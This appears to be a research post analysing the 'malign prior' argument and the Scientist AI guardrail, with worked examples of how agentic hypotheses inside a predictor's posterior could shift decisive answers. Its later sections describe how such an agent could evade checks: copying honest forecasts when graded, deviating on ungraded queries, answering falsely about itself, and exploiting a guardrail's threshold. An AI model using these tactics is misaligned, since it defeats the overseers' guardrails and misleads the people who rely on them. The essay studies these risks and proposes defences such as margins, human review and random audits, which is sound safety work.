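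Write A(x) for the probability that the agentic hypotheses give to the context x, and B(x) for the probability that the honest remainder gives it. The new share is

w(x) = wA(x) / [(1 − w)B(x) + wA(x)]

Suppose saboteurs start with a share of only 0.001, and the town asks, "Given that the lock on the sensor is missing, will the next report be 'clean'?" A saboteur has a 50 percent chance of having removed the lock. Without a saboteur, the chance that it is missing is 0.05 percent. The context is 1,000 times likelier under the agentic hypothesis, and the new share is

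0.0005 / (0.0004995 + 0.0005), or about one half

The agent could move an ordinary answer by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but it can move the answer to this question by up to 50 percentage points.

If the lock really is missing, this inference is sound, and the town should suspect sabotage. But a small share before the question doesn't guarantee a small influence on the answer. The less probable the context is under the honest remainder, the less protection a small share can give. For example, if the honest remainder gives a context a probability of one in a million, an agentic hypothesis that starts with a 1 percent share and gives that context a probability of 1 ends up with a share of more than 99.9 percent.

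Contexts like this would be rare if they were drawn from the honest remainder's distribution. The average of A(x)/B(x) over all contexts, weighted by their honest probabilities, can't exceed 1, so a ratio of 1,000 or more has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring. This is reassuring for a predictor that reads sensor reports as they come in, but much less so for one that answers questions, because people choose the contexts and often ask about situations that have never happened. An agentic hypothesis may also be unusually good at predicting which questions people will ask, since its agent cares about how they use the answers.

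*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives the example of somebody who wants help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They ask a predictor to continue a document, written today, that contains a full solution. Such a document is very unlikely to exist, so the predictor has to explain it somehow, and one explanation is that a malign superintelligence wrote it and tricked everybody into believing it. The request has made a hostile author more probable, and the predictor writes what that author would write. The paper notes that the predictor might settle on a milder explanation, such as a world where alignment research is further along, which would limit how strange its predictions become.

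The same paper shows a harmless version of this in GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. When the model had to name the author of its own article on the future of AI, it named "an AI writer". The AI writer, like the malign superintelligence, is a guess about who wrote a text, so it is closer to a character than to an agentic hypothesis about the world. The reweighting is the same in both cases. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a language model in these terms, as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component whose weights a prompt can change a lot.

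One defence is to refuse questions with very improbable premises, as Bengio and colleagues propose in their 2025 paper. Their main reasons are that such questions are numerically unstable and that a capable AI could use them as loopholes, but refusing them also limits the reweighting. The denominator in the formula for w(x) is the averaged probability of the context, and the numerator can't be larger than w. If the system refuses every context with an averaged probability below 1 percent, a share of 0.001 can grow to at most 0.001 / 0.01, or 10 percent.

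Almost any detailed context is improbable. A particular sequence of 20 coin flips has about a one-in-a-million chance, and a page of ordinary text is far less probable. A probability cutoff strict enough to keep the agent's share small would exclude most useful questions, so it can work only for short premises such as "suppose the dam fails".

### Why a premise that somebody sets is different

The share doesn't grow if the predictor treats the context as an intervention, meaning something that somebody has set from outside, rather than as an observation. Suppose the town's engineer took the lock off the sensor herself to test it. The missing lock is then no longer evidence of a saboteur, because the town knows why it is missing, and a predictor would be wrong to raise the saboteur's share to one half.

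*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the mistake with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from watching an expert who always knows where the prize is. When the expert opens box 1, the model can correctly conclude that the prize is there. When the model has to choose for itself, it has no evidence about where the prize is, so it picks at random and opens box 1. If it then treats that choice as the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, when the real probability is one half.

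The remedy is to leave out of Bayes' rule the factor that measures how well each hypothesis predicted the choice. Causal theory writes an intervention that sets x as do(x). The probability of a hypothesis H then stays as it was:

P(H | do(x)) = P(H)

In the box example, this rule keeps each arrangement at one half, whichever box the model picks. The same rule removes A(x) and B(x) from the formula for the agentic share, so w(x) equals w. The agent can still take the premise into account when it chooses its answer, but it gains no weight from having expected the premise, so it can move the answer by no more than its original share.

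In their 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues apply this rule to the system's own released answers. The Predictor must be able to forecast what would happen if a given answer were released, but supposing the release may change only its beliefs about the future. They class the causal hypotheses with the past, so the hypotheses' weights don't change. An agentic hypothesis therefore can't gain weight merely because the guardrail is used to predict what a release would do. To teach the Predictor the distinction, they suggest explicitly marking interventions in its training data and including small, deliberate cases where a prediction affects the outcome.

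This protection doesn't cover everything in a question. If a passer-by finds the lock missing, the town needs the predictor to treat that as evidence, because a predictor that treated it as an intervention would never learn about real sabotage. The asker can have the predictor treat an imaginary premise either way, but the choice changes the question. "Suppose somebody places a solution to alignment on this desk" is an intervention, so it leaves the agent's share unchanged. But it also leaves out how the solution came to be written, which a predictor would normally use to work out what the solution contains.

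The predictor also has to get the causal order right. Ortega and colleagues point out that if somebody placed the prize after seeing which box the model had picked, the choice could determine where the prize is, so the beliefs about the boxes should change even under an intervention. A network that has the causal order wrong will apply the wrong rule, and may count a premise as evidence for the agent when somebody merely set it.

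## Could agentic hypotheses hold a large share of the posterior?

Averaging limits an agent's influence to its share of the posterior, which helps only if that share is small. If agentic hypotheses held 99 percent of the posterior, they could change almost any answer to almost any other.

It is easier to discuss the share as a ratio. If the agentic hypotheses together have r times the posterior weight of the honest remainder, then

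w = r / (1 + r)

Agentic hypotheses hold about 0.1 percent of the posterior if the ratio of their total weight to that of non-agentic hypotheses is 1 to 1,000, and 99.9 percent if it is 1,000 to 1. Posterior weight is proportional to prior times likelihood, so the ratio depends on how simple the agentic hypotheses are and how well they fit the data.

### The case for a small share

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues use a prior that halves a theory's weight for every extra bit in its description. A theory in their world model is a set of variables, each with a few direct causes. Making part of it pursue a goal requires more instructions, which lengthen the description. Ten extra bits divide the prior by 2^10, or 1,024, and Bengio and colleagues expect elaborate agency to need many more than ten.

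The other reason is accuracy. The neural network that approximates the posterior has limited computation. If it also has to work out a long-term plan for taking over, it has less left for predicting, so its predictions get worse somewhere. Bengio and colleagues conclude that an agentic theory is penalized for both reasons.

Suppose the honest theory of the town's water sensor is complete, and adding a saboteur to it takes ten more bits. If both theories fit the data equally well, the saboteur theory's share of the posterior is 1 in 1,025, and it can change an answer by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

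But the share is a sum over all agentic hypotheses, and there may be many. Saboteurs could differ in what they want and in when they plan to strike. If 1,024 saboteur theories were each ten bits longer than the honest theory and fitted the data equally well, together they would weigh as much as the honest theory, so their share would be one half.

Complete cancellation is unlikely, because every one of the 1,024 ten-bit strings would have to describe a working saboteur. More realistically, ten bits specify that somebody with an aim is writing the reports, and another ten specify which of 1,024 aims it is. Each theory's share then falls by a factor of about a million, but their combined share falls by a factor of only 1,024. The bits that pick one agent out of many don't reduce the total share, so elaborate agents as a group aren't necessarily penalised much more than simple ones.

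The accuracy penalty is even weaker for an agent that predicts faithfully until an important moment, because it loses no accuracy before then. In the water example, the saboteur fitted the first four reports better than the honest hypotheses did. The point about computation applies only to the network. The exact posterior has no limit on computation, so a hypothesis can describe any amount of planning without fitting the data less well.

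Both penalties also assume that the agent is an addition to a finished honest theory. The main argument for a large share denies this.

### A shorter route through another universe

Paul Christiano made that argument in a 2016 blog post, and Mark Xu set it out at greater length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The argument concerns the Solomonoff prior, which gives a computer program of K bits a weight of 2^−K. The probability of a string of data is the total weight of the programs that print it. To predict what follows 0101, a predictor compares the weight of the programs that print 01010 with the weight of those that print 01011. A program's weight doesn't depend on how long it takes to run.

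The shortest program for a task can be an indirect one. Xu imagines a version of Python in which every character outside quotation marks must be typed ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program would then be to put it in quotation marks and add a short command that runs the quoted text as ordinary Python. If the modified version had safety features that ordinary Python lacked, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass them.

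Christiano and Xu argue that a universe with agents in it could be a detour of this kind. An honest program for the town's sensor has to specify the laws of physics, the sensor's location in the universe, and how to turn the sensor's state into "clean" or "dirty". The laws may be simple, but picking out one device on one planet takes many bits.

The agentic program instead specifies a simpler universe and reads its output from a place that intelligent beings in that universe control. Xu estimates the program's length using the Game of Life. The rules take about 6 bytes, a starting pattern that could lead to intelligent life takes 8, and an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals takes 2. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu's full range is 10 to 1,000 bytes.

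The beings simulate other universes to find people they could influence, those who make important decisions with a prior of this kind. Their plan to predict those people's data faithfully and mislead them later adds nothing to the length of the program. One objection is that a predictor that turns hostile must be longer than one that doesn't, because something has to specify the turn. Xu replies that the program specifies only a universe, and the beings work out the strategy themselves. The same reply applies to the ten bits of "agentic instructions" in the 2025 paper, since nobody writes instructions for these beings.

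The beings also save bits by predicting only data that matter to them. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the beings' own world, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. If the beings ignore everything else, they can give each remaining case a billion to a trillion times more weight, which saves 30 to 40 bits. This saving is called the *anthropic update*.

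Suppose, using invented numbers, that the laws of our universe take 100 bits to specify and locating the sensor takes 200, so the honest program is 300 bits long. The agentic program takes 128 bits to specify its universe, and its inhabitants divide their predictions evenly among 2^100 important data streams, which adds 100 bits. The agentic program is then 228 bits long, 72 bits shorter than the honest one, so it has 2^72 times the weight. But if locating the sensor takes only 100 bits, the honest program is 28 bits shorter than the agentic one and has about 270 million times its weight.

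Xu also argues that the description of the beings' universe is short compared with everything else a program must specify. Xu estimates that the observations behind an important decision contain at least a million bytes of information, so any program that fits them is at least that long. But the ratio of two programs' weights depends only on the difference in their lengths, so adding 16 bytes to a million-byte program still divides its weight by 2^128. To match the honest program's weight, the description of the other universe therefore has to replace something at least as long in the honest program.

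### Counting the bits

Michael Cohen, who later co-authored both of Bengio's Scientist AI papers, disputed the argument in his *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, and Christiano replied at length in the comments.

Cohen's first objection is that the beings can't see the program's output. They don't know which part of their world the program reads, or how it turns what it reads into bits. For every program that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally short one writes a 0 instead. Cohen concludes that the beings can't steer the output.

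Christiano answers that they can guess, and can send the same message through many channels at once, such as huge structures or extremely energetic particles. Suppose they use one frequency of light for 1 and another for 0, and a program reads them the wrong way round. Its output is then inverted and doesn't match the data, so it drops out of the posterior. A wrong guess therefore reduces the beings' weight but doesn't push the forecast in the wrong direction. The honest program also needs a rule for reading its sensor, so Christiano thinks the relevant comparison is between the easiest channel the beings can control and a camera on Earth, whose builders never considered how a program might read it. He expects the beings to win this comparison easily.

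Cohen's second objection is that a program could make the anthropic update without any beings. It could look directly for streams of data that matter to decision-makers and give those more weight. This program would have the same advantage, and nobody inside it would want to mislead anyone. Cohen estimated the lengths of both routes:

| What the program has to specify | Estimate (bits) | Range (bits) |
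|---|---|---|
| Intelligent beings emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output hasn't already started | 18 | 10–30 |
| The beings guess the channel correctly | 25 | 15–60 |
| They decide to send the important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to mislead at some point | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the route through agents | 81 | 44–187 |
| Direct program without agents | 30 | 18–100 |

The third estimate was 40 bits until Christiano's questions led Cohen to lower it. On these figures, the route through agents is 51 bits longer than the direct program, so the direct program gets about two quadrillion times as much weight. But the ranges are wide, and they show only where Cohen thought each estimate might settle after another hour's work. If every estimate for the agents were at the bottom of its range and the estimate for the direct program were at the top, the route through agents would be 56 bits shorter.

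Christiano objected to counting the first three items separately. A single program could search many possible worlds for patterns that look like deliberate messages, and he thought this search would be simpler than one for important decision-makers. Cohen agreed that it would save a lot, but tentatively put the two searches within 8 to 15 bits of each other. The last two items come to 20 bits, which means about one civilisation in a million tries to mislead people in this way. Christiano found this rate surprisingly low, though not indefensible.

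Small changes in these guesses greatly change the share. If the two searches are equally long and the routes differ only by the 20 bits, the agentic share is about one in a million. If most civilisations that could try would do so, the share rises to about one half. If the search for messages is also 8 bits shorter, the share is 99.6 percent. Nobody has written either program, so the argument doesn't establish that the share is large, but it does show that the ten-bit penalty isn't enough to conclude that the share is small.

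### A ratio of 2^100

In another online discussion, Christiano considered a safety method that becomes more demanding as the ratio of the agentic hypotheses' weight to the true hypothesis's weight grows. He assigned "significant probability" to a ratio of 2^100 or more. At that ratio, the true hypothesis would hold less than one part in 10^30 of the posterior, and the limit on the agents' influence would rule out almost nothing. Cohen replied that agents might well have a meaningful overhead.

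With a ratio that large, the beings wouldn't need to try very hard. Christiano points out that if they have 1,000 times the weight of the intended hypothesis, they hold 99.9 percent of the posterior. If they toss a coin and try only on heads, they still hold 99.8 percent. This makes it harder to argue that the attempt would demand too much of them, since even a 1 percent chance of trying lowers their weight by only about 7 bits.

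Another participant in that discussion thought a large ratio might not be a mistake. If the laws of physics are simpler to describe as part of somebody's simulation, perhaps we should believe we live in one. If they aren't, the ratio should be modest. Christiano replied that the simplest program that predicts well needn't correspond to what anybody believes about reality.

Cole Wyeth also used to think that the Solomonoff prior amounted to correct reasoning, but *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) describes a specific flaw in the prior. It doesn't assume that the predictor is running on a computer somebody uses, so under the prior the data could just as well come from inside a star. An honest program therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a decision-maker, while a program containing beings who simulate only decision-makers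 doesn't need those bits.

Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign "in practice", because the other universe must meet many conditions. It must be simple, and life must evolve in it fairly early, since specifying a very late moment could take many bits. Its inhabitants must have enough computing power to run a vast number of simulations and care about influencing universes they will never visit. Wyeth also expects agentic hypotheses' share of the posterior to fall as important moments pass without interference.

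The researcher Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, replies that the simulators could stop each simulation after interfering with it and start again from an untouched copy, so their weight would not keep falling. Dai also suggests that a trillion simulations of our world could greatly outweigh the original. But singling out one simulation among a trillion takes about 40 bits, which cancels the gain from having a trillion of them, as with the 1,024 saboteurs. The simulations outweigh the original only if the group as a whole takes fewer bits to specify than the real planet.

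If the agents' advantage comes from something the prior leaves out, designers could add it. The same participant proposed penalising a hypothesis for the length of its physical laws, but allowing it plenty of length for the rules that connect those laws to a sensor. The beings would then gain little by knowing where to look. Christiano worried that they could exploit any remaining mistake in the prior. The other participant answered that beings from a universe favoured by some bias would usually share that bias, and so choose the wrong targets.

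The Scientist AI might avoid much of this problem, because its 2026 design labels each recorded claim with details such as its source and date. If the system treats these labels as part of the question, no hypothesis has to specify where the data come from, and the agentic hypotheses lose much of their advantage. If it treats the labels as more data to explain, the honest hypotheses still need extra complexity to explain them.

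A better prior may not fully solve the problem. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi argues that the Solomonoff induction part isn't essential and that a more general argument can replace it. If so, predictors with quite different priors could face the same danger.

### Limits on computing time

*Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate, lists ten posts published between 2018 and 2025. One is Charlie Steiner's 2022 post, "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." Like Wyeth, Steiner accepts at least some of the argument about the ideal prior but does not treat it as a serious practical threat.

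Computing time is one reason to distinguish the Solomonoff prior from the predictors people use. No program can compute the prior exactly, so these predictors can only approximate it. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that a practical approximation has to favour programs that give answers quickly. A program that runs an entire universe before giving an answer is extremely slow, so the beings inside it can influence the ideal prior but not the predictors people use.

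The post adds that the beings would always send their message too late. To find out what to send, they would have to simulate people whose predictor is running the beings' universe. That inner copy can't run faster than the universe that contains it, so by the time the simulation reached the moment when the predictor reads their message, that moment would be far in their own past.

A commenter on the post replies that the beings don't need a full simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without simulating the government. The commenter accepts that a predictor with the most efficient possible algorithm would be safe, because no agent inside it could predict better than the other hypotheses. But real predictors aren't that efficient, so an agent with a better method could still gain posterior weight.

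In the comments on Wyeth's post, one reader suggests considering only programs below a certain length that finish within a certain time. The resulting predictor would keep a useful guarantee of the original. Its total error over all predictions, in bits, couldn't exceed roughly the length of the best program that meets both limits. Another commenter objects that a time limit would usually exclude our universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes so much computation.

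A time limit therefore rules out both programs in Christiano's comparison, one that simulates our universe to find the sensor and one that simulates somebody else's, and leaves only shortcuts. Many of these would be harmless approximations, like the rules of thumb scientists use. But the commenter thinks the search could also find a more efficient predictor with its own goals, which could wait as long as it liked before making a false prediction.

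Bengio and colleagues build a similar preference for speed into the Scientist AI. In their 2025 paper, they expect the approximate posterior for large molecules to give more weight to the rules of chemistry than to the equations of quantum physics, because the equations would take too long to solve. A theory that requires more computation than is needed to explain the data would be at a great disadvantage, which should exclude nearly any theory that has to simulate a civilisation before it can make a prediction.

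The ratio of 2^100 is a poor guide for a system like this because it comes from an argument about programs with no limit on running time. The agent to worry about would be small and need little compute. It would lack most of the advantages Christiano describes, so a penalty for extra length would count for more against it. It could still gain posterior weight by predicting well. Christiano expects the simplest good predictor that fits on a real computer to reason about which parts of the world are worth its attention. Such reasoning doesn't require a goal that depends on how people use the answers, and neither side has shown how often the reasoning and the goal would occur together.

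### Rival agents

Xu considers the objection that agents with different goals might cancel out each other's influence, and gives two replies. First, weight falls so steeply with length that a single simple universe may hold most of it. Second, if 100 universes have equal weight, the agents in each could act with a probability of 1 percent, so that they rarely interfere with each other. Christiano thinks that rivals would probably make deals early in their histories to avoid wasting resources. Wyeth doubts that this would be easy, since civilisations in separate universes may struggle to reason about each other.

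For a system that averages, rivalry changes which way the agents push but not how much of the posterior they hold. Suppose the agentic hypotheses hold 99 percent, and half of that weight goes to agents that give a harm a probability of 1 and half to agents that give it 0. Their pushes cancel, and together they give the harm a probability of one half. If the honest remainder gives it one in a thousand, the averaged report is

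0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about 49.5 percent

If the honest remainder instead gives the harm a probability of 99.9 percent, the reported probability is about 50.5 percent. Nobody has steered the system towards a goal, but people can learn almost nothing about the danger from its answer. Rivalry between the agents is a protection only when their total share is small, because their opposing pushes then leave the answer close to the honest one.

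### Would a dominant agent give itself away?

Bengio and colleagues (2026) give a reply that doesn't depend on counting bits. They argue that an agentic explanation that dominated the posterior would make the guardrail more cautious. They also argue that it would be easy to detect, because people could ask the Predictor to explain its data.

Suppose the saboteur hypothesis holds 90 percent of the posterior, and the town asks whether a saboteur is writing the reports. If the hypothesis simply describes a saboteur, it gives "yes" a probability of 1. The averaged probability of "yes" is then 90 percent, so the town learns that a saboteur is probably writing the reports.

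But if the saboteur chooses its answers, it also chooses its answer to this question, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0. The remaining, honest hypotheses also give it 0, because none of them contains a saboteur. The averaged answer is therefore 0 whether the saboteur's share is 1 percent or 99 percent.

A hypothesis can give false answers about itself because its output doesn't have to match what it contains. In the Game of Life example, the program prints whatever is in a certain cell, and its inhabitants control that cell. If somebody asks whether agents are choosing the output, the inhabitants can make the cell output "no". Sensor reports won't reveal that the answer is false either, as long as the inhabitants have predicted every report correctly so far.

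The effect on caution also reverses, with the guardrail becoming less cautious as the agent's share grows. Suppose the agent has a 90 percent share and assigns an action a 0 percent chance of doing harm, while the honest remainder assigns it 40 percent. The averaged estimate is 4 percent, so a guardrail that blocks actions above 5 percent lets this one through.

Bengio and colleagues consider a malicious process that gives a plausible explanation and then underestimates harm. They treat it as hidden in the network's weights, where it makes the Predictor depart from the true posterior, and they rely on training to penalise the departure. This is reasonable for an inner optimizer, but with an agentic hypothesis the false explanation and the low estimate are both part of the true posterior, so training has no error to penalise.

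Their design does make lying harder, because training also penalises answers that contradict each other. If the agent accepts that a valve is open and that the pipe leads from a chemical store to the reservoir, it can't easily deny that chemicals will reach the reservoir. It has to base its lie on something nobody has observed, such as a filter inside the pipe, and keep to that story in every related answer. A careful questioner might ask about the filter and send somebody to look, but they would have to think of it first, and one such false belief may be all the agent needs.

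People have a better chance of finding an agentic hypothesis if they can read the hypotheses themselves. The world model in the 2025 design generates theories, which Bengio and colleagues want people to be able to understand. If it draws them in proportion to the posterior, a theory with a 90 percent share appears in about nine draws out of ten, whatever answers it would give. Ten draws would all miss it with a probability of one in 10 billion. They would miss a theory with a 1 percent share about 90 percent of the time, so this method is much better at finding a dominant agent than a minor one.

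The 2026 design relies more on the Predictor's own answers. The Explainer proposes explanations and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true, so an agentic hypothesis in the Predictor's posterior can influence those estimates. If the Explainer proposes that a saboteur is writing the reports, a saboteur hypothesis with 90 percent of the posterior can help to reject that explanation.

Reading the theories can also fail to reveal an agent. In Christiano and Xu's argument, the program's text doesn't mention one. It contains the rules of an unfamiliar universe, a starting pattern and an instruction to read one cell, and a reader might have to run the program for a very long time to discover that anyone lives there. Still, a theory of a town's water supply that begins with the laws of another universe should make people suspicious, and they could set it aside without knowing who its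 inhabitants were.

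## Can a small share decide the few answers that matter?

An agent with a small share of the posterior doesn't need to influence most answers, because most forecasts don't affect what anyone does. It can predict honestly in those cases and shift only the answers to *decisive queries*, the questions whose answers change an important decision. Averaging limits how far it can shift each of those answers, but a very small shift can be enough to change some decisions.

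### A guardrail that blocks at 5 percent

Suppose a guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is 5 percent or more, and agentic hypotheses hold 1 percent of the posterior. The honest hypotheses, which hold the other 99 percent, put the probability of harm from one action at 5.04 percent, so the guardrail should block it. An agent that wants the action allowed puts the probability at 0. This lowers the average to 0.99 × 5.04, or 4.99 percent, and the guardrail allows the action.

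For another action, the honest estimate of the probability of harm is 4.1 percent, so the guardrail should allow it. An agent with 1 percent of the weight wants the action blocked, so it puts the probability of harm at 100 percent. The average rises to 0.99 × 4.1 + 0.01 × 100, or 5.06 percent, and the guardrail blocks the action.

For a threshold t, an agentic share w and an honest estimate B, the agent can get an action released if (1 − w)B is below t, and can get it blocked if (1 − w)B + w is at least t. Solving for B gives the honest estimates at which the agent can change the verdict:

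| What the agent achieves | Honest estimate | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Releases an action that the guardrail should block | 5% to 5.05% | 0.05 percentage points |
| Blocks an action that the guardrail should release | 4.04% to 5% | 0.96 percentage points |

With a threshold of 5 percent, the range of estimates that a small share can turn into false alarms is about 19 times as wide as the range it can turn into missed ones. The ratio is (1 − t)/t, so it depends only on the threshold t, as long as the share is no larger than t. With a threshold of 1 percent, the ratio would be 99.

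An agent whose share is larger than a guardrail's threshold can block any action, however safe. For example, an agent with a 1 percent share can do this if designers set the threshold for a harm like a pandemic at one in a million. Designers would soon notice if the agent blocked everything, but they might not notice if it blocked only a single vaccine.

The agent gains much less by getting actions released. A wrongly released action has an honest risk of at most 5.05 percent, and the guardrail would have released one at 4.99 percent anyway. With a small share and a direct threshold, wrongly released actions are therefore barely riskier than the riskiest actions the designers chose to accept.

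The threshold matters far more. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) compares several guardrails over 10,000 simulated episodes. A guardrail using the averaged estimate prevented every death at a low threshold, but deaths were frequent at a higher one. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many deaths at a threshold of 10 percent.

### What a margin buys, and what asking a person buys

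If designers are confident that the agentic share is at most 1 percent, they can prevent every wrongful release by lowering the threshold from 5 to 4.95 percent, because an agent with that share can't pull an honest estimate of 5 percent any lower. The drawbacks are small, since the guardrail now also blocks actions with honest estimates between 4.95 and 5 percent, and the agent can cause false alarms when the honest estimate is above 3.99 percent instead of 4.04.

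Bengio and colleagues propose a margin for another reason. Their Predictor only approximates the posterior, so they would leave room for the expected error when comparing its answers with a threshold. A wide enough margin could cover both problems. More computing power should reduce the approximation error, but it does not reduce an agent's share of the exact posterior.

A margin against wrongful releases makes it slightly easier for the agent to cause false alarms. To protect against both, the system can ask a person about close cases. If the agent has a 1 percent share and the threshold is 5 percent, the system would release actions below 4.95 percent, block those at 5.95 percent or above, and ask about the rest. The honest estimate must be below 5 percent whenever the average is below 4.95 percent, and at least 5 percent whenever the average is at least 5.95 percent. The agent can therefore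 cause unnecessary questions, but it can't cause a wrong automatic verdict.

The number of questions depends on the share and the threshold. With a 30 percent share, the system would have to ask about everything between 3.5 and 33.5 percent. With a 1 percent share and a threshold of one in a million, the range would run from just below one in a million to about 1 percent, which could include most ordinary actions. The person also has to be available, because if the system returns "no prediction" and nobody acts, the result is the same as a block.

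### Predictions that nobody checks

An agent loses share for a wrong prediction if the system later learns the true answer. Bayes' rule multiplies the agent's odds by the probability the agent gave the true outcome, divided by the probability the honest remainder gave that outcome. Suppose an agent with a 1 percent share gives an event a probability of 10 percent, the honest remainder gives it 90 percent, and the event happens. The agent's odds fall from 1 in 99 to 1 in 891, a share of about 0.11 percent. After two more errors like this, its share is about 0.0014 percent.

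An agent that copies the honest prediction loses none of its share, because its probability equals the honest one. Its best strategy is therefore to copy whenever somebody will check the answer, and to deviate on *ungraded queries*, where the system never receives the true answer as evidence.

Many decisive queries are never graded. When a guardrail blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have done harm. The agent therefore has more room to cause false alarms than wrongful releases, and false alarms are also less likely to reduce its weight.

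A wrongful release can produce evidence, but that evidence often favours the agent. In the guardrail example, the agent gave harm a probability of 0 and the honest remainder gave it 5.04 percent. If the action does harm, the agentic hypothesis is ruled out. About 95 percent of the time the action does no harm, and the agent's odds then rise by about 5 percent.

Evidence can also arrive too late, as in the water example, where the town acts before the day-five report. The prospect of losing all its weight doesn't deter an agent that has no further use for that weight.

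Bengio and colleagues deliberately delay some of this evidence. They keep the outcomes of the Predictor's released predictions out of the current training run to avoid rewarding it for the effects of its answers, which helps to prevent an inner optimizer. Those outcomes can enter only a later run, as ordinary observations in a larger dataset. Until then, an agentic hypothesis already in the posterior can deviate repeatedly without losing weight, unless somebody supplies the outcomes as context for a question.

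Designers could make it harder for the agent to predict which answers they will check. Suppose they investigate one blocked action in ten, chosen at random, and add the results to the system's evidence. An agent that needs only one false alarm has a 90 percent chance of escaping investigation. If it needs fifty, the chance that none is investigated is about 0.5 percent. Random checks are therefore much better at stopping long plans than at stopping single deviations. If the checks deter an agent permanently, its predictions are the same as the honest ones and it does no harm.

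### How many errors the evidence allows

When the true answer always comes back, there is a limit on how often the average can be badly wrong, even if agents hold nearly all of the posterior. Suppose the correct hypothesis predicts every outcome with certainty and has a prior of 2^−100. The averaged probability of the whole sequence of true outcomes is a sum over hypotheses, and the correct one alone contributes 2^−100. So

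P(x1, x2, …, xn) ≥ 2^−100

By the chain rule, the left-hand side is also a product of the probabilities that the average gave to each true outcome in turn:

P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × … × P(xn | x1, …, xn−1)

None of these factors is greater than 1, and each factor of one half or less at least halves the product. If there were 101 such factors, the product would be below 2^−100, which is impossible. The average therefore gives the true outcome a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, however long the sequence is.

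This budget allows fewer severe errors than mild ones. The average can give the true outcome a probability of 1 in 1,000 or less at most 10 times, but a probability of 90 percent or less up to 657 times.

Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) give a closely related bound in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*. At each step, the averaged probability of the true outcome falls short of 1 by some amount. If the true sequence takes K bits to specify, these shortfalls add up to at most K × ln 2, or about 69 for 100 bits.

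Ray Solomonoff proved a bound in 1978 that also covers worlds that involve chance. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* states this bound for yes-or-no outcomes, where the expected squared differences between the averaged and true probabilities add up to less than half of K × ln 2, or about 35 when K is 100 bits. Hutter also shows that the Solomonoff predictor makes only finitely many errors on any sequence that a program can generate.

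When outcomes are partly random, agents have more room for small shifts. The bound of 35 limits the sum of the squared shifts, and a shift of one percentage point adds only 0.0001 to that sum, so the bound allows about 350,000 of them. Most would make no difference, but a shift of that size can change a guardrail's verdict when the estimate without it is close to the threshold.

### Following only the heaviest hypothesis

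Using only the most probable hypothesis prevents an agent with a small share of the probability from influencing the system's answers. But if many agentic hypotheses are each more probable than the true one, the system may have to make an error to rule out each of them.

Suppose the town's predictor has eight hypotheses with almost equal weights. The true one predicts "clean" every day. Each of the other seven describes a saboteur who predicts "clean" until a chosen day and then "dirty". The first saboteur switches on day one, the second on day two, and so on to day seven. Hypotheses whose saboteurs switch earlier have slightly more weight than those whose saboteurs switch later, and the true hypothesis has slightly less weight than any of them.

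A system that follows the heaviest hypothesis starts with the saboteur who deviates on day one. When that prediction fails, it drops the hypothesis and moves to the saboteur who deviates on day two, and it continues this way until it has been wrong seven days in a row. Averaging over the hypotheses gives "clean" a probability of about 7/8 on day one and 6/7 on day two, falling to about one half on day seven, when only one saboteur and the true hypothesis remain. The average therefore favours the true outcome on every day except the last.

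About 2^100 hypotheses can each have a prior of at least 2^−100. If the true hypothesis has a prior of 2^−100, a system that follows the hypothesis with the most weight could therefore make about 2^100 errors. When every hypothesis predicts with certainty, it can't make more than that, because each error rules out the hypothesis that caused it.

Poland and Hutter (2005) prove the general result in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*. If the true hypothesis has prior p, the total squared error is at most ln(1/p) for the average and at most about 1/p for a version of the heaviest-hypothesis method. They use an example in which each rival deviates at its own moment to show that the 1/p bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. None of these rivals is an agent, but an agent waiting for its chance would behave the same way.

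Poland and Hutter also give a milder example, with coins of unknown bias. The total error can still be large, but it builds up from tiny errors over a very long time, which they consider tolerable in practice. By contrast, when rivals deviate one after another, the error stays large throughout. All these bounds assume that the system's hypotheses include the true one.

### Why 100 errors may be too many

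Suppose the town makes a million forecasts, of which 100 are decisive, and the average is wrong 100 times, an error rate of 0.01 percent. If the errors fell at random, the expected number of wrong decisive forecasts would be 0.01. If agents chose when the errors happened, all 100 decisive forecasts could be wrong at the same error rate.

The theory can't rule out that a small share decides the few answers that matter, because it limits only the total. Chernov and colleagues note that a predictor as general as Solomonoff's can't have useful guarantees about its accuracy at particular moments.

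Agents can't always use all 100 allowed errors, because ordinary learning also uses some of them. Chernov and colleagues give the example of a 512-by-512-pixel colour image that repeats forever. The image can take about 6.3 million bits to specify, so the original bound allows millions of errors. But a sensible predictor learns what it needs from the first copy, and Chernov and colleagues prove a bound on future errors that accounts for this.

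The derivation of the budget also works from today's posterior instead of the prior. Suppose the posterior contains only the true hypothesis and the agents. If the agents hold 1 percent of it, they can't push the probability of the true outcome down to one half even once. If they have 1,000 times the weight of the true hypothesis, they can do it at most nine times. If the ratio is 2^100, which Christiano considers possible, they can do it 100 times.

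A realistic error budget could still be much larger than 100, because a detailed model of the world or of a person takes far more than 100 bits to write down. In the comments on Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano considers models of a trillion bits. A budget of a trillion errors would give almost no protection, so the ratio of the agents' weight to the true hypothesis's weight is the more useful figure.

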